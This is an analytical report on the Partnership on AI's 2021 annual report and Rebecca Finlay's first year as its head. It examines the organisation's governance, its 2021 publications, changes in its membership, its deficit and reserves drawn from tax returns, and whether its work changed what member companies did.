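# The Partnership on AI's 2021 Annual Report and Rebecca Finlay's First Year in Charge

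## What is the Partnership on AI, and how did Rebecca Finlay come to lead it?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, universities and media organisations to work out good practice in artificial intelligence. It calls its member organisations Partners. Its annual report for 2021, *Creating Impact Through Community*, is a short document that groups the year's papers, workshops and talks under four goals.

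The year 2021 was PAI's first under a new leader. Terah Lyons, who had run the organisation since 2017, left at the end of January, and Rebecca Finlay replaced her, first as acting executive director and from October as chief executive. In the same months PAI rewrote its aims and included one that outsiders can check, which was to change what Partners do. Finlay's letter in the 2021 report is dated February 10, 2021, which must be a mistake, because the report describes events of December 2021 and has a 2022 copyright line. Her letter in PAI's 2020 report, which she signed as acting head, has the same date.

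### How rival companies founded a nonprofit

On September 28, 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's London AI subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. According to the founding press release, reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the partnership would advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices for the field. Members would do research together and publish it under an open licence. They did not intend to lobby governments. The founders promised research resources and money, an undisclosed sum over several years according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

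Their stated reasons were public-spirited. Suleyman (2016), writing for DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said that AI's benefits would depend on public engagement, transparency and ethical discussion as well as good algorithms. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who co-chaired the partnership, told Xconomy that competition was pushing companies to improve their systems ever faster, while research into the social consequences had fallen behind.

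However, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the companies were aiming at least partly to ease public worry about a technology they were building into more and more of their products. Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, gave this view some support when he said that the partnership would "improve customer trust and benefit society". A company can want both to reassure customers and to behave better, but doing the latter may require it to give something up, whereas public meetings and well-made publications may be enough to reassure customers.

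Apple joined in January 2017, according to *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017). It had the status of a founding member, and PAI named its first six independent directors at the same time. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* lists them: Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and five people from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the University of California at Berkeley, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank. The founders had planned a board of ten, but adding Apple and a sixth independent director brought it to twelve.

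Nearly two dozen more members joined in May 2017, including companies such as Intel, Salesforce and Sony and nonprofits such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. OpenAI counted as a nonprofit. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) questioned how much influence the nonprofit members would have where good practice conflicted with the companies' business interests. The doubt lasted, and in 2020 one of the nonprofit members, the digital-rights group Access Now, resigned.

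PAI describes its approach as multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society, academics and others draw up guidance together. Its mission, in the wording agreed with its Partners in 2020, is to bring diverse voices together so that developments in AI "advance positive outcomes for people and society". Staff convene the interested parties, write up recommendations and try to persuade organisations to use them. To become a Partner, a company must apply, win the board's approval and make a contribution each year, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations, which are voluntary. PAI can therefore influence a company only through persuasion, the company's concern for its reputation, or employees who took part in the discussions and carry the ideas back to work.

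### Who governs PAI and who pays for it

Horvitz said in 2016 that the founders wanted a "fiercely independent" organisation. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* lists the rules meant to keep it independent. An older version of the page, which still refers to Meta as Facebook, has the same rules, so they were already in force around 2021.

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. Without this rule, the founding companies, which supplied the first money, could have outvoted everyone else. The nonprofit directors cannot outvote the companies either. A list of directors that PAI published while Finlay was acting head has seven people from companies, who held six seats because Google and DeepMind shared one. The six nonprofit seats were held by Angela Glover Blackwell of PolicyLink, a group that works for racial and economic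 equity, Jason Furman of Harvard, Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University, Carol Rose of the ACLU, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, and Finlay herself. The numbers were even only because PAI's own acting director held one of the nonprofit seats. Horvitz, from Microsoft, chaired the board.

The board must also approve every new Partner, so a company cannot simply pay to join and use PAI's name to look responsible. But the founding companies hold half the votes on who joins, and applicants may include their competitors and critics.

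Directors approve PAI's overall research and strategic framework but have no say over the findings of individual projects. PAI's staff and the Partners working with them decide the content. PAI says this is meant to stop directors from dictating results, even when those results go against the founding companies' profits. The rule protects a paper once work on it has begun, but the board can still leave an awkward subject out of the strategy it approves. Companies can also take part in projects without going through the board. According to the 2020 report, for example, PAI launched its study of why women and minorities leave AI teams in partnership with DeepMind.

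Company contributions go into PAI's general operating funds. PAI classifies them legally as charitable gifts, which are not earmarked and do not buy goods or services. A company therefore cannot pay for a particular white paper or punish one by withdrawing that project's budget, but it can stop giving. Each for-profit Partner contributes every year, so PAI has to keep companies willing to renew while it writes recommendations about their conduct. Its staff can be aware of this even if no company makes a threat. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page from Finlay's acting period described the contributions as taking the form of "membership dues", which more plainly describes a payment that PAI expects annually.

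Foundations provide a counterweight to the companies, and the older governance page lists six as funders: Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. Unlike the companies, philanthropic funders may pay for specific projects with agreed outputs. They were also represented on the board through Sears, who worked for MacArthur.

Together, these rules are a reasonable defence against crude interference, where a sponsor demands that a sentence be removed. They do much less to stop sponsors from influencing the choice of subjects, or to stop people who depend on sponsors' goodwill from being cautious.

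### From Lyons to Finlay

PAI's first executive director, Terah Lyons, had previously advised the US chief technology officer at the White House and then held a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. On December 16, 2020, she and board chair Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020) that she would leave on January 31, 2021. Lyons cited a new opportunity and personal commitments, and wrote that PAI had grown from an experiment into "a lasting institution". Horvitz particularly praised PAI's work on safety, including a public database of incidents in which AI systems had caused harm. He named Finlay acting executive director and promised a global search for a permanent one.

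Finlay had been vice-president for engagement and public policy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation and PAI Partner, and had sat on PAI's board since early 2020. At CIFAR she had founded a programme on AI and society, run government relations and built long-term funding partnerships. She was therefore experienced in getting researchers, officials and funders to work together, which is most of what PAI does. She took up the acting post in February 2021 and kept her seat on the board.

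Her letter in the 2020 annual report promised to renew PAI's strategic plan in consultation with the Partners. Work began within weeks. On March 11, she and Horvitz wrote to the Partners and gave them two months to respond (Finlay, 2021, *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input*). They asked which questions about responsible AI were becoming critical, what PAI in particular could contribute, how it could support each Partner's own priorities, and what new ways of working would bring in a wider range of voices. They also conceded that PAI had work to do to counter "structural power differences" within its community. That was a notable admission from Horvitz, the chair and a Microsoft executive, though the letter proposed no specific remedy.

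After its search, PAI announced on October 26, 2021 that it had appointed Finlay, who was already doing the job, as CEO. She still held the post in September 2026, when she signed the Fortune commentary *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) as PAI's chief executive. In a letter to the Partners in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, Horvitz called the board's decision unanimous. He credited her with leading a consultative planning process, focusing the organisation on its "most impactful programs", and building good relations with board, staff and Partners. The focus on those programmes suggests that PAI had narrowed its choice, but Horvitz did not name any programme that it had closed or cut back. He was also writing as chair to explain his board's choice, and he praised how Finlay ran PAI without claiming that any company had changed its behaviour as a result.

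In the Partnership on AI's press release, Finlay also focused on the organisation when she described the job. She said that PAI's multistakeholder approach equipped it to "help society grapple with AI", that the work was becoming more crucial by the day, and that she would take it forward with the Partners.

### The plan she brought to the Partners

Finlay presented the renewed plan at an online-era gathering of Partners in December 2021.

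According to the Partnership on AI's *Envisioning the Next 5 Years in AI*, Finlay said that collective action had become more important, and perhaps harder, since PAI's launch. She also said Partners had told her that PAI needed to "renew and redefine its partnership" with them.

The centre of the plan is a theory of change, which is an organisation's account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants. As the Partnership on AI's *Our Process* sets it out, PAI holds itself responsible for three results:

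- timely meetings that include experts and the people most at risk of harm from AI;
- influential, high-quality resources and recommendations;
- public reports that demonstrate progress in Partners' practice and in public policy.

PAI hopes these will contribute to four wider outcomes: an international, inclusive and equitable PAI community, a better-informed public, government innovations in public policy, and changes in practice by Partners and others.

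The old aims were considerably different. In early 2021, PAI's *About Us* page still listed developing and sharing best practices, advancing public understanding, providing a platform for discussion and encouraging socially beneficial uses of AI. PAI could meet most of those goals through its own activity, such as publishing a set of best practices or holding a discussion. But Partners decide whether to change their own practices, so by adopting such change as an outcome and promising to report publicly on progress towards it, PAI gave outsiders a stricter test of its work than before. PAI still limited its commitment, since it undertook only to "contribute" to the four outcomes and measures its own success by the three results.

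The plan also sets criteria for new work, which should offer PAI and its Partners clear room for action, need the kind of public voice PAI can provide, fit with its other projects and extend its global reach. To judge the last of these, PAI asks whether Partners are committed to the work, for example through funding or engagement. This is partly sensible, because companies are more likely to adopt recommendations on a subject they care about. But it also gives Partners' willingness to pay some weight in the choice of subjects, which is in tension with the rule that company money is not earmarked.

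The 2021 report groups the year's work under the four outcomes, which it uses as its goals, but much of that work began before the plan. In their March letter, Finlay and Horvitz had already announced reports for that year on responsible publication of research, attrition among AI workers, and the conditions of people who label data. PAI had started all three lines of work under Lyons. Finlay therefore spent her first year largely finishing work she had inherited, and the projects PAI chose under her own plan came later.

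## What did the 2021 report say the Partnership had achieved?

In *Creating Impact Through Community*, the Partnership on AI (PAI) presents its year as a series of successes and links each to one of the four goals in Finlay's plan. Most of the successes are papers, so judging them requires checking what PAI asked people to do in those papers and whether anyone did it.

### How PAI expects discussion to lead to change

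A one-page chart in the report traces the revised theory of change from Partners' activities, through PAI's actions and their results, to the four goals. Partners suggest topics, discuss new problems, contribute expertise to PAI's drafts, share their work with each other, and take part in pilots and policy meetings. PAI's staff spot trends, define the issue, bring people together, and develop and promote recommendations. They are also supposed to measure and report. The chart lists the results as international meetings, high-quality resources, and insights turned into action.

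In data labelling, for example, the sequence might begin when a Partner raises the problem of badly paid labellers. PAI would bring together AI companies, labelling firms and labour groups, write guidance with their help and present it to company staff. A product manager would try it on one project, and the company would then change the terms on which it buys labelling. PAI can do most of this itself or with a few willing people. The last step needs a decision by the company's management, and the chart does not show how PAI would get one. Pilots come closest to that step, because a Partner applies a recommendation to its own work, but the report describes no pilot that took place in 2021.

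The third result is also vaguer in the chart than in the plan Finlay presented in December, which promised reports on Partners' progress. PAI sorted its finished work into the new categories loosely. The report puts the papers on jobs and on demographic data under public policy, but PAI's web summary, *Annual Report 2021*, lists both under changes in practice.

### What PAI asked companies and researchers to do

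PAI's five main publications of 2021 differ considerably in how much a company would have to do to follow them. The most specific is *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, published on June 17. Data enrichment is the human work of labelling, cleaning and checking data for AI systems, and PAI also includes content moderation. More than 30 professionals, including people from OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, discussed the guidance in five workshops that PAI held in autumn 2020, before Finlay took over.

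PAI wrote the paper for the product managers, engineers and data scientists who buy this work. It recommends that they first run a pilot on a small part of the data and time how long workers take to complete a task, including reading the instructions. They can then work out a price per task from the local hourly living wage. If a task takes six minutes and the living wage is $10 an hour, the price should be at least $1. On crowdsourcing platforms, where workers usually count as independent contractors, PAI wants clients to pay more to cover platform fees, equipment, basic benefits and the unpaid time workers spend looking for tasks.

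Many platforms let a client reject finished work and pay nothing. A rejection can also lower the worker's rating, which makes it harder to get the next job. PAI therefore advises clients to state their criteria in advance, explain each rejection, let workers contest it, and pay when the reason was outside the worker's control. It also advises clients that refuse to pay to promise not to use the work.

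PAI argues that some of this advice would benefit clients too, since clear instructions save time and produce better data. That gives a company a good reason to rewrite its instructions but a weaker one to raise pay, which costs money even if the labels improve. An outsider with access to a company's contracts could check whether it had followed much of this advice, but PAI left open how anyone would verify working conditions across the industry.

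The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published on May 6, is about research that other people could misuse or that could cause harm by accident. PAI pointed out that biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers already had procedures for publishing such work, while AI researchers had only a few experiments. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had required authors in 2020 to write a statement on their work's broader impact. PAI made six recommendations:

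1. Researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power they used.
2. They should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research, for example by holding seminars on it.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change.
4. Leaders should commend researchers who point out harms.
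5. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
6. They should also set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, to decide what to do about papers that pose a significant risk.

PAI had good reason to keep the last two apart. If reviewers rejected papers for the risks listed in them, authors would learn to leave out the worst ones. Under the fifth recommendation, an author who describes a serious danger thoroughly should get credit for it. The experts in the separate review can suggest removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

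PAI expected more from papers that make larger contributions, and admitted that authors might therefore play down their results. It also acknowledged that reviewers were already overstretched, that a list of possible misuses could guide someone malicious, and that companies might write about minor problems to distract from risks in their core business.

The paper is more cautious on matters close to the companies' own conduct. Under further work, PAI mentions concern about companies' influence on their researchers' papers and suggests that authors could disclose any edits their employer made, but this is not one of the six recommendations. PAI also mostly left the release of products for later, although AI companies affect the public mainly through their products.

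In September, PAI published a revised version of the main reference document for ABOUT ML, its project on documenting machine learning systems. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* defines transparency as making a system's properties, purpose and origin clear to users, practitioners and others it affects. It suggests ways to record information about data and models throughout a system's life. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource*, the new version came with reading plans for different groups. Companies buying a system could take requirements for their tenders from one section, and outside auditors could use an appendix of questions to judge whether a system is well documented.

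In her letter, Finlay calls the collection the "leading online reference library" of good documentation practice, but she cites no comparison or usage figures. PAI had not yet run its planned pilots or published the templates or the playbook that would help a company start documenting its systems.

PAI asked less of companies in the other two publications because it was still working out what to ask for. PAI's *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, published in May 2021, starts from the fact that most people live on wages. If AI systems replace workers, demand for labour falls, which reduces employment or wages. Workers then have fewer alternatives and less bargaining power, so the remaining jobs may get worse too. PAI wanted companies to invest less in technology that removes jobs for little gain in productivity and more in technology that makes workers more productive, but it did not want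 to slow AI down.

In the document, PAI proposed that AI companies adopt "shared prosperity targets", either voluntarily or with encouragement from regulators. These would be verifiable commitments to create good jobs and not destroy them, modelled on corporate carbon neutrality targets. They would cover the number, pay and quality of jobs. PAI acknowledged that the company developing a system is often not the one that uses it, and may be in another country. This makes it hard to say whose target should include a lost job. The document is mainly a list of such questions, and no company could have adopted a target in 2021 because PAI had not yet written one.

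*Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making & Its Consequences*, which the Partnership on AI published in December 2021, describes a dilemma for companies that want to test their systems for discrimination. Most tests require data on race, gender or other sensitive characteristics. Without that data, discrimination can go undetected, because a system that isn't given a person's race can often infer it from postcode, income and similar details. But people can be harmed if the data leaks, or if the company assigns them to the wrong category or uses the data in ways they did not agree to. Collecting the data can also expand surveillance of the groups the tests are supposed to protect.

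PAI mainly argued that collecting more data does not always solve the problem. For example, it said that using scores to help judges decide whom to detain before trial may do more harm than any bias in the scores, so work on the bias can distract from the larger problem. Companies had asked for guidance on collecting this data responsibly. PAI replied that guidance would first require a better understanding of the trade-offs, and described its paper as a preliminary perspective. That may be right, but the paper gave companies little they could act on.

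PAI's smaller projects mostly collected views or passed them on. In spring 2021 PAI and the human rights group WITNESS held two meetings where journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America discussed who should have access to tools for detecting deepfakes. Wider access helps people check suspicious videos, but it may also help forgers learn to avoid detection. In the autumn PAI published three articles by its fellow Jeffrey Brown, who had interviewed more than 40 current and former tech workers about why people leave AI teams. The full study had not yet been published. PAI also answered two US government requests for information, on a planned national AI research resource and on a framework for managing AI risks.

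### Outputs, reactions and changes in practice

The evidence in the annual report is easier to assess if we separate PAI's own products, other people's responses to them, and anything organisations did differently.

| Goal | Outputs | Reactions | Changes in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating community | Meetings with WITNESS; December event for Partners; a new head of inclusive research at PAI | None | None by a Partner |
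| Informing the public | 57 speaking engagements; public events; articles on why tech workers leave | Press coverage, including in Wired and The New Yorker | None |
| Encouraging policy innovation | Agenda on jobs; paper on demographic data; two responses to US requests | Praise from Reema Nanavaty | None |
| Fostering changes in practice | Papers on publishing research and on data enrichment; ABOUT ML; company town halls | Editorial in Nature Machine Intelligence; Adobe's statement on joining PAI | A journal's new rule on ethics statements, which PAI does not claim to have caused |

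Nearly all the achievements in the report are outputs. For the second goal, a better-informed public, PAI lists talks and press coverage but no evidence that anyone understood AI better afterwards. For the third, it expresses a hope that the US government "will be able" to draw on its work.

The fourth goal was the hardest to reach. The Partnership on AI's closest reported contact with companies on this goal was discussing its findings on data enrichment in "internal town halls with multiple industry Partners". It does not name the companies or mention anything they did afterwards. The meetings still had some value, because the employees who buy labelling work may have heard the advice directly, but a company can host a talk on fair pay without changing its rates.

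PAI names BBC, BSR, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and OpenAI as Partners whose representatives attended the earlier workshops. Attending did not commit them to anything, and PAI warned in the resulting paper that its contents did not represent the views of any particular Partner. Under the same goal, the report quotes Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, saying that the company was proud to join PAI, though the previous annual report had already listed Adobe as a Partner. The report does not name any technology company that changed a policy, contract or release procedure because of PAI's work.

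The editorial in Nature Machine Intelligence is better evidence. According to the annual report, the journal praised PAI's "timely advice" on publishing research and pointed to its new requirement for ethical impact statements on certain papers. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) also says the journal announced the requirement in an editorial that cited PAI's paper. The requirement changed the journal's practice and fits PAI's fifth recommendation.

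Whether PAI caused it is much less clear. Liesbeth Venema of Nature Machine Intelligence is one of nine people whom PAI thanks for significant contributions to the paper, so the journal was partly praising advice it had helped to write. The journal may just as easily have influenced PAI. NeurIPS had introduced its own requirement a year earlier, and PAI cites an article on such requirements that Nature Machine Intelligence had already published. The annual report mentions that the journal contributed to the paper. But when the Partnership on AI (2021) told US officials in October 2021 that the editorial had endorsed its recommendations, the passage about the editorial did not mention that the journal had helped to write them.

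Nanavaty's praise for the agenda on jobs is not independent either. She leads the Self-Employed Women's Association and called the agenda "very relevant and crucial". The Partnership on AI lists her as a member of the steering committee that guided the agenda's writing, along with staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, but the annual report does not mention this beside her quotation. Her opinion is still informed, and her organisation represents workers, not AI companies.

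In PAI's defence, it published the first of these papers in May 2021 and the last in December. A large company may need longer than that to revise its contracts or review procedures, and may not announce the changes when it makes them. That the report names no such changes is therefore weak evidence that the work had failed. But without examples, the report cannot show that PAI changed companies' behaviour. PAI could at least have named the companies that held town halls or listed the changes they were considering.

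### What PAI stopped counting

The Partnership on AI (PAI)'s 2020 report devoted a page to counts of talks, accepted papers, workshops and research fellows. In the 2021 report, the 57 speaking engagements are almost the only count of activity. The 2020 figures also measured outputs, so they would not have shown whether companies had changed, but readers could have used them to see whether PAI was doing more or less than before.

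The 2020 report also has a paragraph labelled "Impact" for each of PAI's five areas of work. Most of these describe papers and events, but in one, PAI reports that a US national security body had recommended ABOUT ML to Congress as a model for documentation in government agencies. The 2021 report describes no public policy achievement as strong as this, even though policy had become one of the four goals.

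PAI seems to have assembled the later report with less care. Finlay's letter mentions a database of ways to counter misinformation, but the rest of the report never describes it. The letter's mistaken date is probably left over from the previous edition, which came out on February 12, 2021, according to a list of posts on PAI's website.

The most surprising omission from the 2021 report is the AI Incident Database, which Horvitz had praised when Lyons's departure was announced. PAI had given it a full page in the 2020 report, when it held more than 1,000 incident reports, and presented it as a tool that product managers could search before a launch to avoid repeating other companies' mistakes. PAI gives no reason for leaving it out, though its staff were still calling it "PAI's AI Incidents Database" in the paper on demographic data, published in December 2021.

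## How did its partners, staff and finances change in Finlay's first year?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) lost a few Partners in 2021 and spent $2.46 million more than it took in. It could afford the deficit because it had built up large reserves in its first two years. Several senior employees from Lyons's time had also left, while the board stayed almost the same until 2022.

### Which Partners joined and left

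The Partnership on AI counted 98 Partners in its 2020 report and 95 a year later. The 2021 report breaks the total down by region, so the 2021 figures below are sums of those regional counts.

| Type of Partner | 2020 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 52 | 53 |
| Academic | 26 | 24 |
| Media | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 98 | 95 |

PAI's 95 Partners came from five continents, as the 2021 report says, but 68 were in North America and 15 in Europe. Asia had nine, Oceania two and Africa one, a nonprofit in Kenya. South America had none, although PAI and WITNESS had held one of their two meetings on deepfakes for people there. The count may understate PAI's reach a little, because global bodies such as UNICEF probably count as North American. The imbalance still matters for subjects like data labelling, because many data labellers live in poorer countries.

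PAI's annual reports do not list the Partners that left. The best clue is an undated list of 93 names on PAI's old website. It seems to be later than the 2020 report, because it uses newer names for some Partners, such as Sama for Samasource. Five companies from the 2020 report are missing: the consultancy Accenture, the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Facebook and Google. Facebook and Google were probably left out by mistake, since both had people on PAI's board and PAI gave both a page on its new website in July 2021. Adding them back makes 95, the same total as in the 2021 report.

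Accenture, Affectiva and SoftBank are therefore the most likely to have left, but the evidence on SoftBank is conflicting. The 2021 report still counts three industry Partners in Asia, and the three Asian companies in the 2020 report were Samsung, Sony and SoftBank.

The changes by type are even less reliable, because PAI did not sort its Partners consistently. The 2020 report lists the Allen Institute for AI and the education group AI4ALL as academic, but by July 2021 PAI's website listed both as nonprofits. The website also listed the BBC as a nonprofit, though the report calls it a media Partner. A change of one or two Partners in a category may only reflect relabelling.

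No organisation clearly joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2021. Every name on the old website's list also appears in the 2020 report, allowing for changes of name. On the new website, the first company page PAI posted after July 2021 was for the software company Intuit, on January 12, 2022, though Intuit could have joined a little earlier. The next nonprofit pages date from May 2022. Growth resumed that year, when six nonprofit Partners, including The Associated Press and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, took the total above 100, according to PAI's announcement.

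PAI had lost its only Chinese company before Finlay took over. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, joined in 2018 and left in 2020, so it was not among the 98. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises Wired's report on the departure. Baidu blamed its own financial difficulties and the high membership fee, which Wired estimated at a few hundred thousand dollars for companies. Experts thought that tension between the United States and China had more to do with the decision.

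Baidu had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019, so the fee can't have been much of a burden. But a company looking for savings may still cancel a membership that brings it little, so the two explanations are compatible. Baidu said that it was discussing renewal, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, but it is not on PAI's 2025 list. The DeepLearning.AI item says that Baidu's exit left PAI without a Chinese presence, but this was true only of companies, since the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy remained a Partner.

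### A deficit covered by reserves

Like other US nonprofits, PAI files a public tax return called Form 990 each year. The figures below come from *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of these returns. Net assets are what PAI owned minus what it owed at the end of the year.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) | Net assets ($ million) |
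|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

The 2021 deficit was the largest in the returns from 2017 to 2024. Spending hardly changed from the year before, but revenue fell by $1.7 million. About three quarters of the fall came from contributions, which dropped from $7.30 million to $6.03 million. Most of the rest came from rental income, which fell from $416,000 to zero and returned in 2022.

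The comparison with 2020 makes the fall in contributions look worse than it was, because 2020 was a good year for contributions. In 2019, PAI raised $6.14 million, only slightly more than in 2021, and spent $7.25 million. Its deficit more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, mainly because costs grew by over $1.2 million. Costs had already reached the 2021 level before Finlay took charge.

The returns do not separate company contributions from foundation contributions, so they do not show whose giving fell. If Accenture, Affectiva and SoftBank did leave, and each had been paying what Wired estimated, their departure could explain much of the drop. A foundation grant that ended, or that PAI had recorded in full the year before, could explain it equally well.

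Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor promises it. Their accounts can then show a surplus at first and deficits later, as they spend the money the way the donor intended. This may partly explain PAI's early surplus and later deficits. Its founding companies originally supported it with multi-year grants, and in 2017 and 2018 it took in $13.9 million more than it spent. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, using up a little over half of that surplus.

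PAI's 2021 deficit shows that its income that year could not support an organisation of its size. PAI had to raise more, spend less or keep drawing on its reserves, and in the next two years it mostly drew on its reserves. A deficit covered by reserves is not in itself a sign of bad management or of donors losing confidence, and PAI was not about to run out of money. At the end of 2021, its net assets equalled more than a year of spending, though donors may have restricted some of the money to particular projects.

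Reserves also affect PAI's independence, because savings allow it to keep operating if something it publishes leads a company to stop giving. By the end of 2023 its net assets had fallen by 45 per cent in three years, so losing a large contributor would have done more harm than before.

PAI recovered in 2024, when contributions rose to $8.38 million and it had its first surplus since 2018. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year confirms the totals. The 2024 contributions may again include grants meant for later years, so it is too early to say that PAI has ended its deficits for good.

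### New staff and a nearly unchanged board

PAI employed 38 people at some point in 2020, the last full year of Lyons's team, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) for that year. ProPublica's summary of the return lists eight paid employees. Only two of them, the chief operating officer and the general counsel, are on a staff list that PAI published while Finlay was acting director. Besides Lyons, PAI had lost its policy director, its head of fairness research, its chief of staff, a research scientist and a research fellow. Some of them may have left before Finlay took over.

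PAI lost its policy director shortly before it made innovation in public policy one of its four goals. None of the 28 people on the staff list has "policy" in their job title. PAI still answered the two US government requests for information that year, and its 2023 return lists a head of policy, Stephanie Ifayemi.

PAI's spending on pay, not counting benefits, also fell from $5.09 million in 2020 to $4.50 million in 2021. Total spending stayed level, so its other costs must have risen by nearly $600,000.

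Finlay filled several gaps by promoting people already at PAI. In November 2021, Tina Park became PAI's first Head of Inclusive Research and Design. As a research fellow, she had led a project on how to involve a wider range of people in designing AI systems. According to PAI's *Welcoming New Team Members and Roles at PAI*, her new job was to make its research, programmes and work with Partners more equitable and inclusive.

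The post was a concrete step towards reducing the "structural power differences" that Finlay and Horvitz had acknowledged in March, because Park could change whom PAI consulted and how. She has since left to run Upturn, a nonprofit Partner of PAI.

The other staff changes were directly related to the papers PAI published that year. Stephanie Bell, another research fellow, became a research scientist and led the design of the corporate targets from PAI's agenda on jobs. Madhulika Srikumar, who worked on the responsible publication of research, took on a planned project on safety norms for AI products, a subject that the May paper had largely put off. Christine Custis, who already led fairness research and ABOUT ML, also took charge of AI safety. This put three of the five areas in the 2020 report under one person, which may have helped PAI coordinate them but also left it with fewer senior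 specialists.

The board changed much less. Ten of the eleven directors listed in the 2020 return also appear in the 2021 return, which adds Greg Corrado of Google and omits Thore Graepel of DeepMind. So the people who had overseen PAI under Lyons chose her successor and approved the new plan.

After Finlay became CEO, PAI changed its rules on who could sit on the board. The Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced that the board would grow to 18 members over three years. The board kept its balance between companies and public-benefit organisations, but the company seats were no longer reserved for the founders. In principle, this weakened the founding companies' control of half the votes.

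Six new directors started in October 2022. The Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity* named the first three, from the BBC, the Brookings Institution and Meta. The other three, according to the Partnership on AI, came from DeepMind, the University of Washington and the International Institute for Peace in Vienna. Meta and DeepMind were founders, so the new rule did not immediately bring in many other technology companies. The founders are still prominent. Jerremy Holland of Apple has succeeded Horvitz as chair, and three more recent appointments to the board included one director from Google DeepMind and one from IBM.

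### Membership and funding since then

PAI is now considerably larger than it was in 2021, with 142 Partners according to its *Our Partners* page. Thirteen joined in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. PAI named ten of them in an announcement, including the Korea AI Safety Institute, which is a government body, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. PAI had Partners in 17 countries by then, up from 13 in the 2020 report.

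Companies provided 53 per cent of revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to the Partnership on AI (PAI). The MacArthur Foundation, an early funder, granted PAI $750,000 that year for a little over three years, according to the foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*. Without its corporate income, PAI would have to cut much of its work or find new donors on a large scale. The 2021 report doesn't give a similar split, so the two reports don't show whether PAI has become more or less dependent on companies.

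The 2025 report also lists Partners by name. The online version lists the same names under "Funders and Partners", and they include foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, so the list is not an exact record of membership. It does show that all the founding companies have stayed, including Facebook, now called Meta, and so has OpenAI. Six of the 17 companies in the 2020 report are missing: Accenture, Affectiva, SoftBank, Samsung, McKinsey and the advertising agency Essence. Newer names include JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the IKEA retailer Ingka Group, which mainly use AI in businesses outside technology.

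Of PAI's likely critics, the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, are still listed as partners, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is not. The foundation was still on the old website's list, so it probably left after Finlay took over, though the date and reason are unclear.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is also not a member, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat on PAI's first board. Anthropic can still follow PAI's published guidance, but it is not among the members PAI is trying to persuade.

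## Did its 2021 work change what member companies did?

### Access Now's resignation and Lyons's reply

In October 2020, the digital-rights group Access Now resigned from PAI after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had not seen PAI change how member companies thought or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted outright bans on facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible, and had concluded that PAI would never support them.

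Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, replied in VentureBeat (2020) that PAI had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She said member companies were already making small changes, and she hoped PAI's work with them would produce results over the following year. Because she named that period herself, 2021 is a fair year on which to judge PAI.

Her examples of small changes were weak. PAI helped oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build detection software, and Facebook and Microsoft had taken part. But taking part in a competition does not change how a company runs its products. She also said that PAI had influenced how some companies handled fairness and transparency, but she declined to name them, so nobody can check the claim.

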